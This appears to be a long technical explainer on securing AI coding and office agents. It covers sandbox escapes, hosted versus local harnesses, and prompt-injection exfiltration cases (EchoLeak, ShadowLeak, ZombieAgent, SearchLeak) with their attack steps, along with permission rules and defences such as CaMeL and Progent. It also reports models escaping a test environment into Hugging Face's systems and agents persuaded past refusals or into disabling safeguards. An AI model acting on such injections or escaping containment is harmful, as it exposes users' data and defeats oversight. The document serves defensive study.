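As Check Point describes it, the fix changes when the redirection can take effect but doesn't stop a project from setting the router address. A developer who trusts a malicious project might still send everything the agent reads to the attacker, who could then rewrite tool calls as any malicious router can. A harness could prevent this by accepting a router address only from the user's own settings, or by showing the new address and asking the user to approve it separately. The first option would inconvenience teams that distribute their gateway's address through the project.

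The same settings file could also run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu used it to start a program as soon as the developer trusted the folder, and in another case before the developer could read the prompt asking whether to trust it. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning and now blocks a project's MCP servers until the user approves them. Developers should still check a project's settings files before opening it in a harness, because these files can have the same effect as a program.

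The flaws in Claude Code and OpenClaw's management page have the same cause as the one that made LiteLLM send out its provider keys. In each case, the software accepted a destination from an untrusted source and attached a real credential to the request.

### What a sandbox limits

An operating-system sandbox applies rules to a tool before the tool starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks every attempt to open a file or make a connection. For example, the rules may let a command change files in the project folder but not read SSH keys. The rules apply even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, because the kernel's checks don't depend on the model.

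A container gives the tool its own file system and network, which include only what the owner has added. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape, but it takes more memory and effort to run.

When its owner turns on sandboxing, OpenClaw uses containers by default. A container starts with no network connection and an empty working folder, and it doesn't inherit the keys in the host's environment variables. OpenClaw also won't add common credential folders, such as the one for SSH keys, to a container. These are strong limits, but an agent without a network can't install packages or call online services, so many owners will probably relax them.

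Even then, the control process runs on the host, outside the sandbox, as do any commands the owner has allowed to run with elevated access. In one mode, OpenClaw sandboxes group chats but not the owner's main conversation. This protects against other people in a group, but not against a hostile web page that the owner asks the agent to read.

In the spring of 2026, McKerchar found in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most harnesses offered a sandbox but most left it off by default. Users of both Claude Code and OpenClaw had to turn it on themselves. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, was easier to install but still didn't enable the sandbox automatically. Defaults change quickly, so users should check the current setting rather than assume that the harness isolates its tools.

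A sandbox also can't protect what the agent needs for its work. If an agent holds a password for a task and can reach the internet, it can leak that password without breaking any sandbox rule.

### Escapes that leave the sandbox intact

In July 2026, the security company Pillar published a series of ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent could usually escape without breaking the sandbox itself, by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

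An attacker can get around even a correctly working sandbox because a coding agent must be able to change the project folder, which other software on the machine also uses. A code editor may look there for the program that runs Python files, and a version-control extension may scan the folder for settings. If a hijacked agent has changed those files, the editor or extension can run the attacker's command with the user's full access.

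Daniel Vaughan's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026), a commentary on the research, counts seven escapes: three in Cursor, two in Antigravity and one each in Codex and Gemini CLI. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors released patches, while Google lowered the severity of two findings, probably the two in Antigravity.

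There is some case for a lower rating, because the attacker first has to hijack the agent, part of the fault lies with the program that trusts files in the project folder, and developers already face a similar risk when they download a stranger's project. But a sandbox is meant to contain a hijacked agent, and a user who turns it on will reasonably expect it to protect the rest of the machine.

Patches can close the known routes, but any extension that acts on project files may open another. A harness can reduce the risk by stopping the agent from changing files that other programs treat as settings. A more thorough solution is to run the editor, its extensions and the agent together inside one container or virtual machine, so that a program exploited through the agent's files is isolated too. The user still has to be careful about opening those files outside it.

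Built-in browsers have created a similar problem. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports a class of flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious page could use the browser's trusted position in the tool to steal credentials and read local files. It could also get an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

### Running the model on the same machine

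A model that runs locally needs no outside router or provider, so prompts can stay on the machine. But if the harness uses a cloud model as a backup, one failure of the local model could send the whole conversation to an outside company.

Running the model locally doesn't change what the harness's tools can access, so it protects the user's privacy from providers much better than it protects the user's machine from attackers.

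Using a local model may make a successful injection more likely. Most personal machines can run only fairly small models, and OpenClaw's maintainers warn that small and older models are generally easier to hijack. They recommend that owners of small models sandbox every session and turn off web search and browsing unless they tightly control what the agent reads. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, and the INFUSE tests showed that size is an imperfect guide to how easily a model can be hijacked.

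Local model servers can also make it easier for an attacker's text to pass as a system instruction. Chat models use special strings to mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic remove these strings from incoming text, but some programs for running models locally may treat a copy in a web page as a real marker. OpenClaw removes the markers of several common model families from outside content, but it may miss less common ones.

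Strangers may be able to reach the model server, which accepts prompts over a network connection and often requires no password by default. This is fairly safe while the server accepts connections only from the same machine. If the owner opens it to other devices, for instance to use a powerful desktop computer from a laptop, a mistake in the network settings can also expose it to the internet. Containers make this mistake easier because, as OpenClaw's maintainers warn, Docker can expose a port despite firewall rules that the owner expected to block it.

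A stranger who finds an exposed model server can use its hardware for free and slow down the owner's agent. If the server also lets callers replace models, the stranger could substitute one that returns malicious tool calls. The owner would then face the same tampering they had avoided by no longer using outside routers. An owner who needs access from another device should put the server behind a private network connection and require a key.

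## Is a cloud-hosted harness safer than a local one?

A cloud-hosted harness is usually safer for the user's computer, because the agent's commands run somewhere else, but it isn't necessarily safer for the user's data. People often connect hosted agents to their mail, documents and code, and a hijacked agent can misuse those connections from a server that the user can't inspect.

### How a hosted harness works

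When a user starts a task, the operator creates a container or virtual machine for it and copies in the files the task needs. The agent runs its commands there. The operator also sets the network rules for these machines, or gives the customer a central page for setting them.

The agent reaches the user's other accounts with tokens. To connect Gmail, for example, the user signs in with Google and approves specific permissions, such as reading mail. Google then gives the operator a token that carries those permissions, so the operator never learns the password. The operator can usually use this access until someone revokes it, even while the user's laptop is off.

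A careful operator keeps these tokens off the machine where the agent works. OpenAI advises developers to use a credential broker, a separate program that adds the token to approved requests on their way out. A hijacked agent can't copy a token it never receives, so the attacker can't keep using the account after the task ends. But the agent can still send harmful requests through the broker during the task if the broker's rules allow them.

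Codex Cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in a container in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the setup phase has internet access to install the packages a project needs. The agent then runs without internet access by default. The customer's stored project secrets are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

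A prompt injection in a bug report therefore can't steal those secrets, and with the default settings it can't send the project's code to an outside server. Setup is more exposed because a malicious package that runs during installation, as the fake LiteLLM releases could, would have access to both the secrets and an open connection.

The local version of Codex is also offline by default, and unlike most local harnesses it has its sandbox switched on. The main difference is what the agent can read. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) warns that the desktop app can read any file on the computer even in its strictest permission mode, while Codex Cloud has only the project files it receives at the start. Administrators can block the local version from reading particular files, but they have to know in advance which ones are sensitive.

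Perplexity Computer is a hosted agent for general office work that divides a task among models from several companies. When it launched in February 2026, it used Google's Gemini for deep research, xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 for recalling long contexts (Fortune, 2026). By July it was using more than 19 models. A customer's administrators can restrict which models it uses, so they can exclude models that are easy to hijack.

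Perplexity's help article for companies, *Computer for Enterprise* (Morales), says each session runs in a separate container with its own files and browser and no connection to the company's internal network. In July, Perplexity introduced a sandbox platform called SPACE. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) says each task now runs in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that can start in as little as 5 milliseconds. Passwords and keys stay outside the microVM. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks* notes that independent researchers who took the sandbox apart found no credentials inside.

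Each task gets its own machine, but SPACE can save that machine's memory and files as often as every minute and keep them for up to a week. According to SiliconANGLE, the platform created 1.25 million sandboxes in one week and handled 11.9 million reconnections, or between nine and ten for each new sandbox. If an attacker plants a malicious file on Monday, it may still be there when the user resumes the task on Friday. Computer also has a memory that carries over between sessions, so starting a fresh machine doesn't remove a hostile instruction saved there.

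### What hosting removes and what it adds

A hijacked agent in the cloud can't read the SSH keys on the user's laptop, copy the browser's cookies or connect to a printer on the home network. If it deletes every file it can find, it destroys only a copy of the user's files. This is a large improvement for somebody who would otherwise run a coding agent in auto-approve mode with no sandbox.

Cloud hosting stops protecting a developer's laptop once the developer downloads the agent's code and runs it there, because any malicious part of the code gets the same access as any other program on the laptop. Customers can also weaken the isolation by connecting hosted agents to their private networks. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* explains how to do this through a tunnel, and a hijacked agent could then attack any service the tunnel reaches.

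In exchange, the user gives the agent standing access to online accounts. Perplexity Computer can connect to more than 400 services, according to Adversa AI. It can also watch a mailbox and start work when a condition is met, so a hostile email may reach the model without a new request from the user. An always-on local agent such as OpenClaw has the same problem, but many local agents stop when the user closes the laptop.

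Morales writes that there is "no risk" of Computer's code or browsing exposing anything outside the sandbox. That claim is too strong for the product as a whole, because the same article describes Computer sending emails through the user's account. A sandbox can't prevent a harmful email if sending email is one of the agent's normal functions. Adversa AI reports that an injection in a calendar invitation got past Perplexity's detector, and it considers unchecked output the main way data can leak under the default settings.

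The customer also depends on the operator to protect the tokens. An operator that holds them for thousands of customers is a valuable target, like a shared gateway. In October, an attacker published the malicious LiteLLM release with the help of a token taken from an internal agent platform.

Perplexity lets customers supply their own encryption keys for stored data, and customers can revoke a key to stop new sandboxes from reading that data. This helps protect saved files, but it doesn't help during a task, because the agent needs readable data.

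Customers of a hosted service share its hardware, so an agent that escapes from its sandbox might reach other customers' tasks. A microVM makes this less likely than an ordinary container does, but no operator can rule it out. According to OpenAI, its models escaped from an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported the intrusion, but the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. The incident shows that hosting by an expert operator doesn't ensure containment, though it doesn't show how often a product such as Codex Cloud would fail, because OpenAI ran the tests outside its production systems and with some safeguards off.

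A company's security tools can monitor a local agent's files and connections, but not those of an agent on a server run by OpenAI or Perplexity. Hosting may provide better central records, though. Perplexity's audit logs cover tasks and the use of connected accounts, while OpenAI's compliance export system doesn't cover local Codex, as PromptArmor points out. Such records can help an investigation, but only the server's operator can inspect a request before it leaves the operator's network.

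### EchoLeak: a secret in the address of an image

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The attacker needed only to send an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. The wording seems to address the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier misses it.
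2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and adds the attacker's email to the context.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential text from the context.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the secret in it, out of the company.

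Two other safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only one of the two common ways to write them. The browser also blocked images from sites that weren't on an allowlist, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address it received. The image's address pointed to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

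The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot couldn't send email, so removing an agent's sending tools isn't enough if another program automatically loads whatever the agent puts in its answers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers didn't have to install anything, which is also an advantage of a managed gateway over a self-hosted one. But they had been exposed for about four months after the discovery, with no warning and no patch they could apply themselves.

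### ShadowLeak: data that leaves from the operator's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it reads their messages as well as the web. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how one email could make this setup leak data.

The email contained instructions that a person might not see, for instance in white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions and took an employee's name and home address from another message. It then opened a URL containing those details on the attacker's server, which recorded the request.

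In EchoLeak, the first request came from the program that displayed Copilot's answer, so a company might have had a chance to notice it. In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the page from OpenAI's servers, so the company's web filter and laptop security software had no traffic to inspect, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware also found no restriction on the sites the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT already limited the sites from which it would display images.

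At first, the agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and for a while it opened the page but left the data out. The researchers eventually persuaded it to encode the data before sending it by presenting the encoding as a security measure. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many there were. The researchers had improved the wording over many failed attempts, using the parts of the model's reasoning they could see, so a first attempt would probably have failed.

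Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The public learned of it on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### How later attacks got around the fixes

To defend against such leaks, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing links. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it found it, but could not add a name or a password to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, shows why this wasn't enough.

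The attacker's email supplied ready-made links, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent spelled out the stolen text by opening the links in order, and the attacker could read it from the server's log. This complied with the new rule because the agent never changed a link. Each choice among the 37 links conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits, so leaking a long document is slow, but a six-digit login code takes only six links.

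Radware also found a way to make the theft continue. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected account in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use a connected account after using its memory. An attacker could therefore use a malicious file to save an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before each later answer. OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December 2025, nearly 12 weeks after the first report.

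*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, January 2026) describes a stricter check. The agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing somebody's password will almost never pass. If an address fails the check, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same check to Deep Research's searches and page visits, the route that ShadowLeak used.

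This rule is much better because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. It still may not stop a message spelled out with public links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests also blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would make this harder but still let a little data through.

Microsoft's experience was similar. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot treated a search term in the link as an instruction to look through the user's mailbox, then put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still arriving.

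The last step was much like EchoLeak. The browser's allowlist included Bing, whose image search fetches images from any address it is given. Microsoft has patched this too, but its 2025 fix had evidently left at least one other allowed service that could send data to an outsider.

Security companies found all of these flaws, and some of those companies sell protection for agents. Their demonstrations show that even for operators with large security teams, fixing one route by which data can leave is easier than closing every such route. The demonstrations don't measure how often criminals steal data this way.

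OpenAI now also offers Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests ChatGPT can make. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes it but quotes OpenAI's warning that the mode doesn't keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so a hostile document could still make an answer wrong. The mode also didn't cover Codex when PromptArmor reviewed it in May.

### Why permitted domains can still carry data out

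An allowlist of domains controls only where a request goes first, and an allowed site can then forward it to another address. The Teams and Bing services forwarded the request to an address the attacker had chosen. Many ordinary sites also redirect visitors, which is one reason OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites.

A permitted site may also let anyone open an account or rent storage. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists about 70 domains in the "common dependencies" setting for Codex Cloud, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. These domains are useful for installing software, but an attacker can also rent space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An injected instruction can tell the agent to send files to that space, and the network rules will allow the transfer because the domain is permitted. PromptArmor reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated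 this attack against Codex, and that it still worked in May 2026.

Attackers can use even a site run by the agent's own maker this way. In an earlier demonstration against Anthropic's Claude Cowork, PromptArmor gave the agent a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Blocking Anthropic's address would have stopped the agent from working.

Codex Cloud customers can also limit the agent to requests that fetch information, which blocks simple file uploads. But a fetch request includes the page's address, and the address can contain data, as it did in ShadowLeak. The limit therefore works well only if the attacker can't read the request records of any site on the list.

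An agent is safest with no internet access, and a short list of allowed sites is safer than a long one. PromptArmor recommends leaving the agent offline or adding only sites that someone has checked for the task. It rates even a hand-picked list as a medium risk. The two phases of Codex Cloud make working offline practical for many coding tasks, because the packages are already there when the agent starts. An agent that researches the web can't work offline, so it is better to keep confidential files out of its environment.

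### Four arrangements compared

The table separates where the tools run from where the model runs. "Local" includes an organisation's own servers. The arrangement in the last column is unusual, but an organisation could, for example, run its own model and send the agent's commands to a rented sandbox.

| Question | Tools local, model local | Tools local, model hosted | Tools hosted, model hosted | Tools hosted, model local |
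|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can a hijacked agent reach? | The user's files, saved logins and network, unless a sandbox blocks them | The same | The files in its environment and every connected account | The same as with a hosted model, plus any link back to the user's network |
| Who sees the prompts? | Only the user, apart from what the tools send out | The provider and any router | The operator and every provider it uses | Only the user if the loop is local; the sandbox operator still sees commands and files |
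| Who holds the keys? | The user | The user, and any router holds the provider keys | Usually the operator | The user for the model, usually the operator for connected accounts |
| Who can see and stop an attack? | The user and the company's security staff | The same, and the provider may block some requests | Mainly the operator; the customer can read logs and disconnect accounts | The operator for the tools, the user for the model |
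| Who patches? | The user, for everything | The user for the harness and tools, the provider for the model | The operator | The operator for the sandbox, the user for the model and any local harness |

Keeping both the tools and the model local is best for people whose data must not leave their own systems and who can maintain those systems. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. This also meant that no stolen credentials went to an outside company. A fully local setup works less well on an ordinary laptop, which can run only a small model.

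Running tools locally with a hosted model suits developers who need both a strong model and access to local equipment or private services. This setup is a good choice only if they keep the sandbox on and connect to a provider or gateway they trust. A company that already monitors its laptops closely has a further reason to prefer it, because its staff can see what the agent does.

A fully hosted harness is the better choice for self-contained coding tasks, especially for people who would otherwise let an agent run freely on their own machine. It also suits users who are unlikely to install updates. The case for hosting is weaker when an assistant has access to a whole mailbox, because the mailbox may be more valuable than anything on the laptop. People who handle medical or legal correspondence should probably leave their email account disconnected.

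Using hosted tools with a local model makes sense for an organisation that already runs a capable model and wants to execute untrusted code away from its own network. The sandbox should then have no route back to that network except the one it needs for its commands. Most individuals would have to maintain a model and still trust an operator, so another arrangement will serve them better.

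## How should an agent's permissions be scoped?

An agent should have only the access that its current task needs, and it should lose that access when the task ends. Security engineers call this least privilege. It applies to both local and cloud-hosted harnesses, because either may execute a call that an attacker wrote, and the agent's permissions determine how much damage that call can do.

### What the user, the task and the tool allow

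An agent should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the task requires it and the tool permits it:

*effective authority* = *user* ∩ *task* ∩ *tool*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. Suppose a developer who can change 40 repositories asks an agent to repair one of them, and the agent's token allows changes to two. The agent should be able to change only the repository it was asked to repair, but if the harness relies on the token alone, the agent can change both. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction: a valid credential may give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take.

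A subagent should never have more authority than the agent that started it. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a restricted agent can use it to get a more powerful one to take actions the restricted agent can't. The models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested were especially likely to run malware when another agent requested it. A harness can enforce this limit on authority by issuing each subagent's credentials itself, as a subset of the parent's, instead of letting the subagent load its own.

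Access should also expire. The attack that led to October's malicious LiteLLM release began with a master key that had leaked in May and still worked five months later. If the key had expired after ten minutes, it would have been useless to the attacker.

Broad permissions create the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. One example is the LiteLLM flaw that let ordinary users make the gateway send them its provider keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents that hold broad authority and accept instructions from untrusted sources. Agents are vulnerable to this problem because anyone whose text they read can try to direct them in plain language. The remedy is to check each action against the rights of the person who asked for it, so a command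 suggested in a stranger's bug report shouldn't give the agent any right to run it.

### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch private data and send it out. GitHub's official MCP server once provided all three by itself, because an agent could use it to read public bug reports, access private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change).

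Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and a user can often do so by splitting the task. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a developer who needs advice from public forums about a fault in private code. One session reads the code and writes a list of questions. A second session searches the web for answers but has no access to the code. A third uses the answers to write a fix. The developer must read each document passed between sessions, because the answers could carry an injection from the web into the third session.

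The trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or makes a payment on a stranger's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

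If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. An email assistant could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working in a test mailbox without private data, or by sending new messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal files. Any hostile text from the web is still in the context, so the harness has to keep every outgoing channel closed until the session ends. That includes images in the agent's answer, the channel that leaked the data in EchoLeak.

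Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data theft, but he later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe when it can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website may have no private data, but a stranger could make it publish a scam. Meta says that the rule does not address excessive privileges, the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. It also says that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

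Neither rule was designed for routers. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only text from trusted authors. This agent complies because it has only properties B and C. But a hostile router handling its requests can rewrite its tool calls even if the agent reads no untrusted text, and can copy private data even if the agent has no tool for sending it. A user should therefore count an unvetted router as both an untrusted input and an outside recipient, which means that any agent handling private data through such a router has the whole trifecta.

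### Keeping keys out of the context

A credential broker of the kind OpenAI recommends for hosted agents attaches the key outside the agent, so the key never enters the model's context. This also protects the key from the model provider and any router on the path.

McKerchar points out that if the agent still writes the web address, an attacker can make it name the attacker's server, and a general-purpose broker may attach the key to that request. A sealed tool avoids this by having the agent choose a fixed operation, such as listing firewall rules, and fill in a few values, while the broker determines the address and the rest of the request. This is less flexible, because somebody must define each operation in advance and the agent can't explore an unfamiliar service. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services.

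Kenney and colleagues tested one broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They work for the company that makes it. They ran code in the sandbox that Corvic's agents use, first with a connection to an economic data service and then with one to GitHub. For each of 16 checks, they wrote down the secure outcome in advance:

- A request to GitHub had to succeed although the code that made it contained no key.
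- The key must not appear in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 common credential locations or in the request as the code saw it.
- Three services that repeat back whatever they receive must not receive the key, and neither must unrelated services.
- The code must not be able to reach the addresses where cloud servers collect their own credentials.

All 16 checks had the expected outcome. The connection to the economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service required it in the address. The key did not leak, but the failure shows that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure each connection is set up correctly.

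This is useful evidence that the basic design works, but 16 hand-picked checks can't establish how often it would fail. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, a compromised destination or heavy simultaneous use, or run a prompt injection benchmark against an agent that used the vault. On their scale of remaining risk, which goes up to 25, the vault lowered the rating for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered the rating for a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent can still delete a database if it can ask the broker to use a key with that right.

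### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL tries to ensure that untrusted text can't add actions to a task. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which decides what to do, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of finding meeting notes and sending a summary to a named employee:

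1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether a policy allows that use. A policy might say, for example, that only people with access to the notes may receive the summary.

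An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program contains only one.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's developers as reporting that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within the developers' threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

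Later tests mostly confirm the security but find a larger drop in task completion. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the strict version more than halved the share of normal tasks the agent completed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but that the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. In the same paper, a filter that uses a model to check incoming text let 7.5% of attacks through and kept task completion at 90%. That paper's figures are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a sample of about 40 cases, so small differences between them mean little. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its attacks to each defence, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced normal task completion the most on four of five models.

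CaMeL lowers task completion partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. It can't look at a tool's result and then decide how to read it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

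Using CaMeL for each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applications, then asked a lead agent to send a colleague a summary of the applications. The lead agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model obeyed the planted instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider.

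Multi-CaMeL divides each request between agents into instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the design is more impressive than the 0.0% result. Hostile data can still influence which of the program's planned branches runs.

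CaMeL needs a trusted connection to its privileged model. Luo and colleagues showed that a router can often defeat CaMeL by altering the program this model writes. A router gains less control by altering the quarantined model's output, because CaMeL already treats that output as untrusted, but it can still copy the data. An organisation could therefore connect to the privileged model directly and send only non-sensitive reading tasks through a router.

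Few users can choose CaMeL's design for now. McKerchar found in spring 2026 that no mainstream harness had adopted it. To add it to an existing agent, developers would have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter.

### Rules for individual tool calls

A policy language is easier to add to an existing agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can cover a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself, for example by letting the agent send Slack messages only to Alice.

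A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could influence these proposals, so Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy may remove permissions, but adding any requires approval. Additions made up only 6% of the updates in tests on AgentDojo. An organisation can also set fixed rules that no task-specific policy can override.

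On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. Shi and colleagues got these results with every addition approved automatically, and the AgentDojo rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model and an attack written with knowledge of the defence. That attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack and 25.8% without Progent. They used only one hand-written attack, so an attacker who searched for the best wording might do better.

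The main difficulty is writing a good policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that having a model update them adds a new weakness. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run locally. When each model wrote its own Progent policies, at least one attack succeeded against 14 of the 15. With CaMeL, few attacks succeeded, but some models often failed to write a program that would run.

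CapLite, the proposed alternative, uses ordinary code instead of the model to derive the policy from the tools' descriptions. The model commits to a list of changes before it reads any untrusted data. The code then blocks each change unless the user's request states its recipient, amount or other target exactly. The table gives averages across the 15 models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
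|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite adds little overhead and blocked every attack that required an action, but the agent using it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended one. If a user tells the agent to pay "the person who sent the invoice", the request doesn't name the recipient, so CapLite has to ask the user. CapLite also doesn't control the text of messages, so an injection could still put a false statement into an email to the right person.

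These results come from agents with narrow tools, such as one that sends an email to a named recipient. Coding agents often have a tool that runs any shell command, and a command can send a file in many ways. *INFUSE* adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's main principle to such an agent and tested five models. Neither adaptation measurably reduced successful attacks. Under Progent's rules, the attack success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini fell from 54% to 17%. Better adaptations might work, but developers shouldn't expect Progent's AgentDojo results to carry over to an agent that can run any shell command. It is safer to start by giving the agent a few specific tools and isolating the shell if it needs one.

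### Letting the data limit the route

Permissions should also cover which models and companies may receive a request. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) observes that common routers choose models based on performance and cost, regardless of how sensitive the prompt is.

*ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) puts a small classifier in front of the models. It labels each question by difficulty and by whether it contains personal data, and questions with personal data go only to models in the permitted region. If the classifier is less than 80% confident, the router treats the question as complex and as containing personal data. If a model fails, its replacement must satisfy the same regional rule. The classifier was 99.2% accurate and added about 7 milliseconds of latency.

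The strict default and the rule for replacements are worth copying, but the classifier suits short banking questions better than agents. It reads only the first 128 tokens, so it would miss a password that an agent read halfway through a session. It can also be wrong with high confidence, and the 80% threshold doesn't catch those errors.

A harness has better information, because it knows which file or service each piece of text came from. It can label the sources in advance, for example as public, internal or secret, and give the session the highest label of anything the agent has read:

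*label*(session) = max *label*(item)

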